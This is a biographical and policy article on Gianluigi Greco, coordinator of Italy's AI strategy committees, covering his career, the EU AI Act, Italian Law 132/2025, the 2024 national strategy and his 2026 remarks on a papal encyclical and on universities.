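# Gianluigi Greco's public statements on AI governance, risk and regulation

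## Greco's posts and the Italian rules on AI

Gianluigi Greco is an Italian computer scientist, the rector of the University of Calabria (Unical), and the coordinator of the two expert committees that the Italian government has set up since 2023 to work on its national strategy for artificial intelligence. In talks, interviews and comments to the press he has spoken about rules and innovation, public research, trustworthy AI and the risks of advanced systems. None of his posts lets him write or enforce a law. His statements matter in Italy because the government has twice put him in charge of the group that advises it on AI, and because for four years he also led the country's scientific society for the field. (He is neither Gian Luca Greco, a jurist, nor Walter Greco, a colleague at Unical.)

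### Career and posts

Greco became full professor of computer science at Unical on 1 November 2017 and director of its Department of Mathematics and Computer Science in 2018, according to Prima Pagina News' *Unical, alla guida del Dipartimento di Matematica e Informatica rimane Gianluigi Greco* (2024). In January 2022 he became president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA), his first national platform. Researchers and professors founded this non-profit society in 1988, and it holds a yearly congress and publishes a journal. It has more than 1,500 members, all professors and researchers, according to the speaker biography in SFSCON's *Gianluigi Greco*.

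Greco's government post followed on 9 November 2023, when Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation, presented him as coordinator of a committee of thirteen experts who were to help draft a new national strategy. The official release, AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), describes Greco as a professor at Unical and president of AIxIA.

Greco became rector of the Università della Calabria in autumn 2025. His predecessor's term ended on 31 October, according to the election notice, *Provvedimento Decanale 1/2025* (2025), and his own runs to 2031. Within weeks the conference of Italian university rectors (CRUI) put him in charge of its work on digital strategy, as the agency Prima Pagina News reported in *Crui & Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025) on 28 November. He remained president of AIxIA until the end of that year, so for about two months he led the scientific society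 and the university while coordinating the government's committee. AIxIA (2026) announced his successor, the robotics researcher Andrea Orlandini, in January. A second strategy committee, also led by Greco, began work in June 2026.

CRUI's biographical page on Greco adds several smaller roles: member of an Italian-Canadian advisory group on AI (2024), member of a ministerial commission on AI in regional affairs (2025) and, since January 2026, Italian contact for a G7 project on AI in government. He also sits on the board of the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. He has commercial ties as well. The University of Calabria's *Gianluigi Greco* lists him as co-founder of two spin-off companies, one in economic simulation and one in online tourism, and the SFSCON biography mentions advisory roles with investment funds specialising in digital technology. Such ties are ordinary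 for a professor of computer science, but they are relevant when he argues for more investment in innovation.

### A theorist of games and databases

Greco's university page lists his interests as algorithmic game theory, database theory, constraint satisfaction, logic programming and some machine learning, chiefly process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its computer logs. One of his papers on pure Nash equilibria (situations in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) won an award in 2008 for showing when they are hard or easy to compute. Another, on how opinions spread through majorities, won an award in 2018.

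*Fair Division with Social Impact* (Flammini, Greco and Varricchio, 2024) studies how to share out indivisible goods when society also has a stake in who gets what. In its example, a government assigns green strategies to companies. Each company cares about its own profit, while society wants the largest cut in emissions. The fairness condition, "envy-free up to one good", allows a company to envy another only if removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy.

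Fairness of this kind can greatly reduce the benefit to society. Suppose ten companies are to share ninety strategies, each company values every strategy equally, and only one company would actually reduce emissions. Society would benefit most if that company received all ninety, but the fairness condition forces an equal split of nine each, so nine tenths of the benefit is lost. The paper proves that with *n* participants, no method that meets this condition can guarantee more than one *n*th of the best social result. It also shows that if participants take social impact into account when they judge whether to envy one another, an allocation exists that satisfies the revised fairness condition and maximizes the benefit to society.

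CRUI's page describes the research as work on systems of "autonomous agents". The agents in papers like this one are players in a mathematical game, though a reader in 2026 may think of language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Greco's interests on the university page do not include the safety of advanced models, which is the study of how to keep highly capable systems from causing large-scale harm through misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. The CSAuthors bibliography *Gianluigi Greco* lists at least 173 papers between 2001 and 2024, and the recent titles concern medical imaging data, neural networks for design problems and the diffusion of opinions. Greco therefore speaks about advanced AI risk as a senior computer scientist with long experience of policy work, not as a published specialist in the subject.

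### What a strategy committee can do

The two committees advise and draft documents. According to the 2023 release, the first was to help the government work out its strategy, and a technical secretariat at AgID, the state's digital agency, was to help write the documents. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Governo* (2026) that the second may hold hearings, request studies and prepare proposals. Its members are unpaid and sign a confidentiality agreement.

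Neither body can pass a law, fine a company or take a product off the market. The committees do not make the final decision on the strategy. AgID's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that, under the national AI law of 2025, the Department for Digital Transformation in the prime minister's office drafts the strategy with support from two national agencies, and the government revises it every two years. A strategy is also weaker than a statute, because it sets out what the government intends to fund and promote, and companies cannot be in breach of it.

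Greco therefore exerts influence by persuasion, since he can shape what ministers read. His remarks are not announcements of Italian policy. Nor can every line of a strategy be taken as his opinion, because a dozen other experts and a secretariat contributed to the text.

### The AI Act

Most of the binding rules come from the European Union. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026.

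| Level of risk | Example | What the Act requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring | Nobody may do it | Eight bans apply since February 2025; a ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, since 2 December 2026 |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | Not yet: 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
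| Limited | A chatbot | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter | Nothing specific | No duties |

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, fits badly on this scale because it has no single use. The Act covers such models in a separate chapter. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also document the model for the authorities and for firms that build on it. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence with public parameters are exempt from this documentation duty, unless the model is among the most capable. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against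 theft. The 2024 text presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and fines have been possible since 2 August 2026. The Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office, so national authorities, including Italy's, have little direct say over the most capable models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the Council and the Parliament adopted in 2026, set the later dates for high-risk uses. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. Standards turn the Act's general duties into requirements an engineer can apply, and a company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October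 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it points providers to a code of practice instead.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the extra time solves little, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and the amendment did not fix this, with changes "more cosmetic than real". Greco has taken part in this debate for years. The Act's heaviest duties have not yet applied to anyone, so any claim up to now that they have held Italian firms back, or made Italian users safer, is a forecast, or at most a claim about firms that changed their plans in anticipation.

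### Law 132/2025 and the two authorities

Italy added a national statute, Law 132/2025, which has been in force since 10 October 2025, according to ANCE's *Legge n. 132/2025* (2025), a notice from the builders' association. It sits beside the AI Act, and its Article 3 states that it creates no new duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond the European ones. What it adds is mostly principles, institutions and money:

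- It turns the national strategy into a legal requirement (Article 19) and names the authorities (Article 20).
- It provides for up to one billion euros of investment in innovative firms working on AI, cybersecurity and quantum technology (Article 23), and it protects works made with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort (Article 25), as a summary in the Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale* sets out.
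- It gave the health ministry 120 days to simplify the use of personal data in research and the labour ministry 90 days to create an observatory on AI at work, deadlines that the law firm Cleary Gottlieb lists in *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA*.

AgID promotes the use of AI and accredits and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the rules. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) is responsible for supervision, carries out inspections and can impose penalties. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for stock markets and insurance keep their role in finance.

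Much of the detail depends on decrees that the cabinet approved in preliminary form on 10 June 2026. Santucci (2026), in *Il Cdm approva la normativa sull'IA. Ecco cosa prevede*, reports that the drafts require human approval for decisions, and that the labour minister promised that no automated system would hire, dismiss or discipline anyone. Federica Meta (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, il governo vara la cornice italiana*, reports that they also include rules on civil liability for damage caused by AI. According to a dossier hosted by the research foundation Astrid, one draft devotes 33 articles to the powers of AgID and ACN and sets up an Italian "sandbox", a supervised space where firms can try out systems. The drafts then went to parliamentary committees, the regions and other authorities for comment. They appear not to have been finally adopted by early December 2026, so AgID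 and ACN have their mandate, but many of the powers they would use to carry it out are still only proposed.

### Basic terms

*Trustworthy AI* is safe, respects people's rights, has a person or body answerable for it, and can be checked by outsiders. Checking can be difficult. In the Commission's example, if nobody can find out why a system rejected a job applicant, it is hard to tell whether the rejection was unfair.

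*Human-centred AI* is the principle that AI should serve people and remain under their responsibility. Greco calls it "the person at the centre". Similar wording is standard in official documents. Article 1 of Law 132/2025, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), refers to an "anthropocentric dimension", and the 2023 release on the committee contains a promise of a tool centred on human beings. Using the phrase commits a speaker to very little, so Greco's position depends on what he thinks it requires, which could be, for example, a human signature on each decision or limits on what companies may build.

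An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, are public. Anyone with enough computing power can run, study and modify it. University researchers can therefore work with the model without permission from the company that built it. However, once people have downloaded the model, the company cannot recall it or switch off a harmful use. The training data and code are not necessarily public.

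### The record

Greco is often in the news but has published few long pieces of his own on AI policy. Much of the record is regional press coverage, some of it closer to celebration than reporting. The 2025 Prima Pagina News article on his CRUI appointment calls him a "guru" and quotes unnamed collaborators who call him a genius. That article and the agency's 2024 article both give October 2010 as his graduation date, although his university page lists him as a visiting doctoral student in Vienna in 2003 and a prize-winner in 2008. Such articles are usable as sources for appointments and direct quotations, but are less reliable on how important or original his views are.

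Slides are another large part of the record, and they preserve the topics of a talk without the reasoning. *Digitalizzazione (e Intelligenza Artificiale) in Calabria* (Greco, 2023) contains headings such as "AI trends" and "Training", university rankings, and a figure of 2.5% for the share of workers in Calabria who are specialists in new technologies, but not what he said about them. Among official and agency reports, the 2023 release names Greco as coordinator but does not quote him, and Radiocor's dispatch on the 2026 committee quotes only Butti.

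A direct quotation is the best evidence of what Greco thinks, even when an editor has cut it. A reporter's paraphrase may overstate or understate his point, and without a transcript, readers usually can't tell which. Committee texts are the longest and most careful documents, but also the least personal, because a coordinator puts his name to compromises he might not have chosen alone.

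## 2022 to 2025: the national strategy and talks as AIxIA president

Greco's talks from these years are consistent with the July 2024 national strategy on nearly every point, though he sounded more certain about jobs in the talks than his committee did in the strategy.

### The 2023 committee

In May 2023, according to the financial newspaper MF, undersecretary Alessio Butti promised an industrial policy that would make Italian industry more independent and build up the country's own skills and research. According to AgID, the experts he presented that November included Paolo Benanti, a professor at the Pontifical Gregorian University who advised Pope Francis on AI, and Maria Chiara Carrozza, the president of Italy's national research council. The group also included computer scientists, a constitutional lawyer, an astrophysicist and a professor of marketing. The announcement describes none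 of them as a specialist in the safety of advanced models.

The government expected the strategy in early 2024, but the full text came out on 22 July, days after the AI Act and as the Senate was starting hearings on the bill that became Law 132/2025. AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) lists fourteen committee members, because Antonio Teti had joined. The committee had evidently finished its work some time earlier, since the strategy's pages on regulators still refer to "current versions" of the AI Act and to article numbers from a draft.

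### What the committee wanted Italy to build

The main principle of AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* is that Italy should make some of its own AI. The committee argued that a country that only buys AI comes to depend on its suppliers and, in time, takes on the values built into their systems. It also saw a gap between Italian research and business. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, with 3,261, but only 15% of its small and medium-sized firms had started a pilot project that year. To close the gap, the committee proposed 24 actions in four areas, plus three that support the rest.

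The EU's post-pandemic recovery fund had paid for many AI researchers on fixed-term contracts, and the committee expected them to leave when the money ran out. In the research chapter, it asked for an extraordinary hiring plan and mentioned that Germany had announced €500 million in 2024 for 150 new professorships in AI. It also wanted publicly funded researchers to have "the greatest freedom" to build datasets and train models, which they would then release as open source.

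On large models, the committee accepted that the investment needed was often too large for Italy, but did not want the country to withdraw. It proposed competitive funding for Italian and multilingual models for specific uses such as public administration and health. Developers would have to disclose their training data, protect copyright, guard against invented content and make AI-generated material traceable. An ethics committee would supervise each project. The text lists spending on such models of €500 million for Germany and €100 million for Britain, but gives no sum for Italy.

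This text treats trustworthy AI largely as a matter of good data and documentation. Every publicly funded project would have to enter its datasets and models in a national register, under a protocol meant to make them reliable "by design". The committee did not ask for tests of dangerous capabilities. This omission matters little for a specialised model that helps a town hall but more for the powerful foreign models that Italian offices also use.

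The other three areas are more about adoption:

- In public administration, the committee wanted guidelines on buying and developing AI, software to help officials draft documents and check them against the law, and a department for AI at the national school for civil servants. Citizens should not have to use a proprietary application to reach a public service.
- For business, it proposed local "facilitators" to assess what a firm needs and put it in touch with Italian software companies, with vouchers to pay for the help. It also wanted more support for start-ups. Italy had 0.68 AI start-ups per million inhabitants, against 2.05 in France and 1.99 in Germany.
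- In training, it wanted some AI teaching in every degree course, including the humanities, and extra funding for universities that provided it. It asked for at least 40 scholarships a year for each of the five branches of the national doctorate in AI.

The committee's doctoral proposal, which comes to 200 places a year, asked the state to keep the programme at about its peak size after European funding ended. Greco's slides of October 2024 put the first three intakes at 157, 159 and 203.

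### Six risks

The committee named six risks: doing nothing, cultural homogenisation, national over-regulation, harm to employment, a wider digital divide, and failure of the strategy itself. The list does not include loss of control over AI systems or catastrophic misuse. The committee did address smaller-scale misuse, proposing tools to detect cyberattacks and research on deepfakes and disinformation.

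The committee did this deliberately, writing that it would examine the risks of carrying out Italy's own strategy rather than list general risks that could apply to any country. For those, it pointed to the AI Act, the American executive order of October 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration, in which the EU and 28 states agreed to cooperate on the risks of AI, especially those of foundation (or general-purpose) models. It also complained that the international debate about risk had at times obscured the benefits, but conceded that badly managed AI could deepen inequality and even endanger democracy.

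A country that trains no frontier models can reasonably leave testing them to others. But the strategy lists slowness as the first risk and aims throughout to speed up the use of AI in offices, firms and schools. If the most capable systems turned out to be unreliable in ways their users could not see, a country that had followed this advice would be more exposed. The committee did not discuss this possibility, though that is only weak evidence about Greco's own views.

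### Over-regulation and a supervisor Italy did not get

The committee was worried about national over-regulation. Firms already had to follow European laws on data, digital markets and online services, and the AI Act was about to be added. The committee wrote that Italy should add no further layers and should help firms with guidelines. It called the cost of compliance a barrier to entering the market and suggested grants or advice to lower it, particularly for high-risk systems. The argument is plausible, but the committee gave no estimate of that cost.

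Greco's committee recommended an agency that would enforce the AI Act, check the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and guide companies through the overlapping powers of the privacy, competition and communications authorities. The committee wanted this agency to work closely with ACN, the cybersecurity agency, but to be independent and separate from it because the two jobs called for different expertise. Instead, the government and Parliament made ACN itself the supervisor through Law 132/2025 and gave AgID responsibility for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

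### Money and delivery

Much of the plan depended on a new Foundation for Artificial Intelligence under the prime minister's office. It would manage a fund, keep the register and publish a yearly progress report. The report would use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers over several rounds. The experts would consider measures such as the number of non-computing degrees that teach AI and the share of small firms that use it.

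The strategy is weak on detail. The committee wrote that it had already given every action an indicator and a target value, but the descriptions of the actions contain neither. There is also no overall budget. The committee decided to measure only whether actions reach their goals, not what they cost, saying that judging costs would require value judgements outside its task. A minister could therefore report that an action had succeeded without showing that it was worth the money.

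The philosopher Luciano Floridi has made a general version of this criticism in *L'Italia nell'era dell'IA* (Floridi and Lovecchio 2026), a study for the Leonardo foundation. He and Lovecchio complain that too many reports come to nothing because they set vague goals and don't specify who must do what, and by when. They do not single out the 2024 strategy, but the criticism applies to it. They also find that Italy spreads its resources too thinly, and that 53.1% of large firms use AI, compared with 15.7% of small and medium-sized ones. The 15.7% is close to the committee's 15%, but the committee's figure counted pilot projects, so the two don't show that adoption has stayed the same. Floridi and Lovecchio's own proposals would cost €800 million to €1.2 billion over 2026-2028, including about €500 million for venture capital. Their target for business adoption in 2030 is inconsistent, at 65-70%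 in one summary and 75% in another.

Neither Greco nor the committee appears to have replied. The committee had foreseen the problem, listing failure to deliver as the sixth of its risks.

### Greco's talks

In July 2023, four months before the committee existed, Greco spoke about digitalisation in Calabria. His slides cover skills, broadband, more than 150 local technology firms, and business incubators that had raised over €6 million. They don't mention regulation or the risks of AI, which is unremarkable in a talk on regional development. The talk does show that he started from the problem of getting a poor region to benefit from the technology.

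*L'IA e le sue applicazioni*, an undated set of slides from Greco's time as AIxIA president, is more technical. In it he described language models as impressively fluent and able to sustain an argument, "but limited" in their reasoning. This was a common view in the first years of ChatGPT, but models have since improved enough to make it outdated. He gave much of the talk to a different kind of AI, in which experts write down rules and a program finds a solution that satisfies them all. A specialist in logic programming, as Greco is, would naturally value such systems because people can read their rules. His example was a hospital that has to schedule chemotherapy around its nurses, beds and drugs.

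Greco made his best-known remark on work at an evening organised by two civic clubs near Cosenza. Progetto Touring's report of the event is undated, but his job titles and a mention of ChatGPT place it between late 2022 and 2025. Greco told the audience that artificial intelligence would not replace jobs, but that people "who know how to use these technologies well" would replace other people. He concluded that universities must help students learn the technology thoroughly.

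This is sensible advice to a student, but as a forecast about employment it leaves out the number of jobs. Suppose a worker with AI produces twice as much as before, and customers want only 50% more. The firm then needs a quarter fewer workers, however well it has trained them all. Training affects who keeps a job, but the number of jobs depends on whether demand grows as fast as output per worker. The remark also depends on the work still needing a person to operate the tool, which becomes less certain as AI systems carry out whole tasks.

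The committee was more careful than Greco, writing that experts did not agree on the effect on employment, that catastrophic long-term scenarios were probably unreliable, and that new occupations would more likely replace existing ones. In its chapter on training, it came closer to his view, arguing that jobs were at risk because workers lacked the right skills, not because of what AI could automate.

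At the same event Greco called AI a technology we cannot do without and must learn "to know, control and steer" towards our goals. Control here means people directing a tool, and nothing else in the report of the evening suggests that he was talking about systems that might resist direction.

### The slides of October 2024

Greco's fullest statement on rules during these years is in the slides from October 2024, three months after the strategy came out. Much of their content summarizes the committee's text. The headings for research, public administration, business and training repeat the strategy's objectives almost word for word, and the start-up figures are the same. Like the committee, he wanted Italy to innovate and not merely use technology developed abroad.

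Greco was more pointed about the AI Act. One of his slides reads that the problem is not AI "but the application we intend to make of it", and that the Act is meant to protect citizens, not to limit research or technological development. He compared its effect to a certificate of conformity. This description fits the Act's four levels of risk better than its separate chapter on general-purpose models. He also had a slide on the duties for ChatGPT, but it included cutting energy use, which the European Parliament had wanted in 2023 but the final Act does not require.

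Greco spoke warmly of the Italian bill and called its billion euros of venture capital "essential" for closing the gap between the country's visible research and its modest effect on industry. This was the closest he came to addressing who would pay for the strategy, but it is only a partial answer, because venture capital funds companies rather than the researchers whose contracts were about to end.

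The slides also show what he meant by AI that people can check. His example of an unreliable answer came from a chatbot he had asked for President Mattarella's comments on Italy's victory over Spain at the 2024 European football championship. Italy had lost that match, but the chatbot made up a proud statement. He also presented a simple test for checking a model. If a system uses people's income, age and sex to make predictions and is right 95% of the time, a tester can shuffle the entries for sex at random and run it again. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on sex. An auditor could use this test without understanding how the model works internally, though it can miss discrimination when another column, such as income, carries much of the same information.

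The last slide is a sentence in quotation marks, with no source: AI can multiply wealth but also increase inequality. The committee had made the same point about the digital divide.

### Open letters and a hearing

AIxIA went further on regulation than Greco is known to have gone in his own statements. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments were arguing that makers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. On 26 November AIxIA was listed first among the organisations behind the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, which urged Italy to support clear rules for these models in the AI Act. The signatories argued that voluntary codes were not enough, and that without clear rules in the Act small European firms would carry the whole burden of compliance for products built on models they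 could not inspect or change.

This argument for regulation on behalf of business is compatible with the strategy, because a government can want firm European duties for a few large developers and no extra Italian ones for everybody else. The letter also mentions "existential risks" to democracy, science and work, which is stronger language than the committee used. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, as did both vice-presidents of AIxIA and Rita Cucchiara, a member of the strategy committee. Greco is not among the individual signatories. He had been coordinating the government's committee for less than three weeks, which may explain his absence, but he has given no known reason. The letter is evidence of the position of the society he led, but only indirect evidence of his own.

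The same caution applies to his one known parliamentary hearing of the period. On 12 February 2025, Greco, Orlandini and Poccianti addressed a Chamber of Deputies committee on behalf of AIxIA about a bill on AI in online commerce (*Audizione AIxIA sulla Proposta di Legge Nr. 1940*, 2025). There are no known op-eds by him or long interviews with him on AI policy from these years, and his known comments on Law 132/2025 concern that law's bill, not the final statute.

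Greco also does not appear to have commented publicly on the two disputes of spring 2023. In March, Elon Musk and more than a thousand others called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Domenico Talia, a colleague of Greco's at Unical, signed the call and warned that the technology could escape its creators' control, according to the press report *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti*. Days later the Italian privacy authority blocked ChatGPT, partly over age checks. Scudiero (2023) remarked in the newspaper Il Foglio that the authority had in effect granted Musk's request. Greco's first known public position on slowing AI down dates from September 2026, when he rejected the idea.

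## 2026: the papal encyclical, the universities and a second strategy committee

In less than two weeks in June 2026, Greco discussed a papal encyclical on AI in a long newspaper interview, lectured to Bank of Italy managers and took charge of a second strategy committee. The cabinet approved draft decrees on AI in the same fortnight. His known remarks since then mostly concern universities, apart from a dispute in September over slowing AI down.

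### Magnifica humanitas

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, to AI and digital technology, as Il Post's *Un'enciclica sulle intelligenze artificiali* (2026) reported on 25 May. Leo opens *Magnifica humanitas* with a choice between building "a new tower of Babel" and a city where God and humanity live together. According to L'Indipendente's *Cosa dice la prima enciclica di papa Leone sul disarmo dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), he builds on *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on labour, and bases his remedies on human dignity and the common good.

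AI takes up less of the encyclical than the headlines suggested. Only 15 of the 245 paragraphs deal with it expressly, according to a commentary published by Astrid. Monsignor Christian Barone, who works on AI and the labour market at the Vatican's department for human development, explained the encyclical in Famiglia Cristiana's *L'IA secondo la Chiesa*. He spoke of the danger of delegating to machines, the benefits for medicine and the need to keep people in control. These themes will be familiar to readers of the AI Act. Greco's interviewer picked out two less familiar themes, the power of a few companies and the claim that a human being is more than a processor of data.

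### The interview of 7 June

Maria Francesca Fortunato interviewed Greco for Il Quotidiano del Sud (*Ai, il rettore Unical Greco*, 2026). She asked about the Church's interest in AI, the concentration of power, what is specific to humans, and the limits of the technology. Greco's replies do not appear to have circulated beyond the newspaper, so any account of his views on these points has to draw on his other statements.

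In Fortunato's summary, Leo warns that a few large companies hold the data, the algorithms and the digital infrastructure. She asked Greco what the risks are without real public control, and whether the AI Act is enough. The Act does little about this worry, because it sets duties for products and models, and a company could meet them all and still own the models and data centres everyone else depends on. The 2024 strategy did treat dependence on suppliers as a danger, and Greco has backed its remedy, which is to build more AI in Italy. That would give customers more choice, but it would not give the public more control over the companies that own the systems, whether Italian or foreign.

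Fortunato also asked what cannot be reduced to algorithms, citing Leo's view that a machine has no experiences, moral conscience or relationships. Italian computer scientists had argued over a similar point a month earlier. Enrico Nardelli and others promoted an open letter inviting academics to explain to the public that AI systems do not understand in the human sense. Giuseppe Attardi refused to sign. In *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, a message to an academic mailing list, Attardi (2026) objected that nobody can define human understanding, so denying it to a machine means little. He wrote that what counts is whether the system can do the tasks people give it.

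Greco's closest known statement to Leo's claim is in his undated slides as AIxIA president, where he called language models fluent "but limited" in reasoning. He was describing their performance, whereas Leo's claim is about what a machine is, so test results can't refute it.

The distinction matters for human-centred AI. One argument for giving people the final word is that they judge better, but it weakens every time a system outperforms them. Another is that somebody must be answerable for a decision, and a machine cannot be. That argument holds however good the systems become, but a person could satisfy it by signing a decision that nobody has examined. In September Greco asked for "skills, controls and clear responsibilities" (the headline quotation in CalabriaNews24's *Intelligenza artificiale, Greco*), which suggests that he relies more on the second argument. Skills and controls partly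 address the problem of unexamined decisions, since a person who has neither cannot examine anything.

Fortunato cited the false answers that chatbots give with great confidence as a limit of AI, and suggested that the quality of the user's prompt still makes the difference. Greco's example from 2024, the invented Mattarella statement, partly supports this. His question assumed a victory that never happened, so the first error was in the prompt, but the chatbot should have corrected him. Careful prompting helps less when people are asking because they don't know the subject, since they may not know enough to avoid a false premise.

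### Work and education after the encyclical

Lawyers, trade unionists, business owners and economists who discussed the encyclical in the Italian journal LavoroDirittiEuropa approached work differently from Greco. They read the text as an appeal to govern AI so that work stays human, dignified and free, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *Leone XIV e l'intelligenza artificiale*. That reading puts the burden on employers and legislators, whereas Greco's best-known remark on jobs, that people who use AI well will replace other people, puts it on workers and the universities that train them. Both groups can have duties, but training gives an employee no say over how a firm uses software to assign shifts or measure performance.

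Fosca Giannotti, an AI researcher at the Scuola Normale in Pisa, is closer to Greco. In *Cosa ci dice sull'IA l'enciclica "Magnifica Humanitas"*, an interview with Carra about the encyclical, she stressed regulation, education and an "ecology of knowledge" that would lead to more sustainable and varied kinds of AI. Greco also emphasises education, and the 2023 committee's fear of cultural homogenisation resembles her interest in variety.

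Greco was due to give the opening lecture at the Calabrian Theological Institute in Catanzaro on 3 December, according to InfoOggi's *Il Magnifico Rettore dell'UNICAL, all'Istituto Teologico Calabro in Catanzaro* (2026). The subject is uncertain, but AI is a plausible guess because Greco is a computer scientist and the encyclical came out that year.

### The Bank of Italy lecture

On 8 June Greco lectured to about 800 Bank of Italy managers. Representatives of both houses of parliament and the presidency of the Republic also attended. *Artificial intelligence and leadership, Bank of Italy entrusts the rector of Unical* (John, 2026), a translated news item that does not quote the lecture, describes its theme as leadership as the ability to listen and relate to others, and the challenges that leaders will face in the age of AI. Valeria Sandei, chief executive of the technology company Almawave,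 spoke after him. The lecture was part of a series of nine events with rectors, entrepreneurs and heads of institutions.

The audience is more informative than the summary. The Bank's strategic plan for 2026-2028 makes adopting AI a priority, to make decisions more efficient, improve services, cut internal burdens and strengthen risk controls. The Bank also supervises financial firms that use AI, so its managers must judge other institutions' systems while introducing their own. Listening could matter a great deal in both jobs, if it means hearing from the staff who first notice that a system is going wrong. It is not known whether Greco made that connection.

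### The 2026 committee

The second strategy committee took office on 18 June. Its thirteen members, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor listed them, come from three kinds of institution:

- Universities: Greco himself, Paolo Benanti of the Gregorian, Giuliano Noci of the Politecnico di Milano, Rebecca Montanari of Bologna, and Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta and Emilio Tosi, both of Milano-Bicocca.
- Government: Rosita D'Angiolella from the legal department of the prime minister's office, Giorgio Maria Tosi Beleffi from the enterprise ministry, Valentina Cardinale from the university and research ministry, and Barbara Caputo from the defence ministry.
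- Other bodies and professions: Andrea Lenzi, president of the national research council, Andrea Orlandini, who succeeded Greco at AIxIA, and Marco Camisani Calzolari, an expert in communicating innovation.

Benanti also sat on the 2023 committee, as did Lenzi's predecessor at the research council. The defence ministry has a seat, so the new strategy could cover purely military uses of AI, which the EU's AI Act does not. Nobody on the list represents AgID, ACN, a trade union or an AI company, though the committee may call businesses and unions to hearings. As in 2023, the official descriptions do not identify any member as a specialist in the safety of advanced models. The committee could commission studies to make up for that if a member sees the need for them.

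Undersecretary Butti, not Greco, announced the aims. He wanted a strategy that would turn the opportunities in Law 132/2025 and the AI Act into "concrete development, trust and responsible innovation", and added that Italy could compete on global markets without giving up the protection of the person. The tone differs from the 2024 strategy, which listed national over-regulation as one of six risks. Butti's government has since written its own national AI law, which he presents as an asset.

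The committee's term runs until 31 January 2027, and the government may extend it. The existing strategy covers 2024 to 2026, and no updated version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Greco may hold firm views on what the new strategy should contain but be unable to discuss them because of the members' confidentiality agreement. His silence on a subject since June is therefore even weaker evidence than before.

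### What the June decree would ask of universities

The draft decree of 10 June has three articles on higher education and research. *IA, il governo affida a università e ricerca la regia della strategia* (Bosco, 2026) describes what each would do.

The first puts universities, public research bodies and academies of art and music at the centre of a national AI literacy programme. They would teach the public, professionals, firms and civil servants as well as their own students, and could work with professional bodies, trade associations and charities. Academic staff who took part would receive credit in their professional evaluations.

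Under the second article, degree courses would include a minimum of teaching on AI's technical, legal and ethical questions, within the limits of university autonomy. The ministry would check progress every year, using indicators drawn up with ANVUR, the agency that evaluates Italian universities. The third article, on research and its use by business, encourages joint projects, co-funded doctorates, start-ups, university spin-offs, supervised trials of new systems, and temporary mobility for professors and researchers.

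The 2023 committee wanted every degree course to include some AI teaching, and the second article would make much of this a requirement. This is one of the clearer cases of a proposal from Greco's committee moving towards law, though the idea was common enough that the ministry may have reached it independently. Credit in a professional evaluation costs much less than the hiring plan the committee also requested, but it does not help researchers whose contracts have already expired.

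Anna Maria Bernini, the minister for universities and research, summed up the decree's philosophy by saying that AI is "an object of use, not a subject of law". This is a clear legal principle, and it prevents a company from blaming its software. She also said that there is always a human programmer before and after the algorithm, which is less accurate. Programmers design how a modern model is trained, but they do not write the rules by which it produces a particular answer, and they often cannot explain why it gave that answer. A law can still make them responsible for the result, even when they do not understand how the system produced it.

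### Greco on teaching with AI

Greco's main known remarks on the subject this autumn come from an event in Rome on 8 October, where he spoke as coordinator of CRUI's digital work. In the headline quotation of Zazoom's *Greco Crui* (2026), he urges universities to take "elements of development" from AI and use them systematically. The rest of the piece paraphrases him as saying that students and teachers should make the best use of AI to ease learning. Zazoom also carries a summary of an undated talk at Didacta, an education fair, in which Greco presented training as a strategic lever of innovation rather than an emergency response to technological change.

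Few rectors would disagree with these mild statements, but the word "ease" is ambiguous. A tool that explains a proof step by step makes learning easier. So, in a sense, does one that writes the proof, but the student may learn nothing from it. A university that wants systematic use has to decide which of these uses to support and how to tell them apart in its examinations.

Google for Education and CRUI organised the October event for more than a hundred representatives of Italian universities. Google's role was not improper, but it is in tension with the 2024 strategy's warning about dependence on suppliers. Universities that build their teaching around one company's products would be a good example of such dependence.

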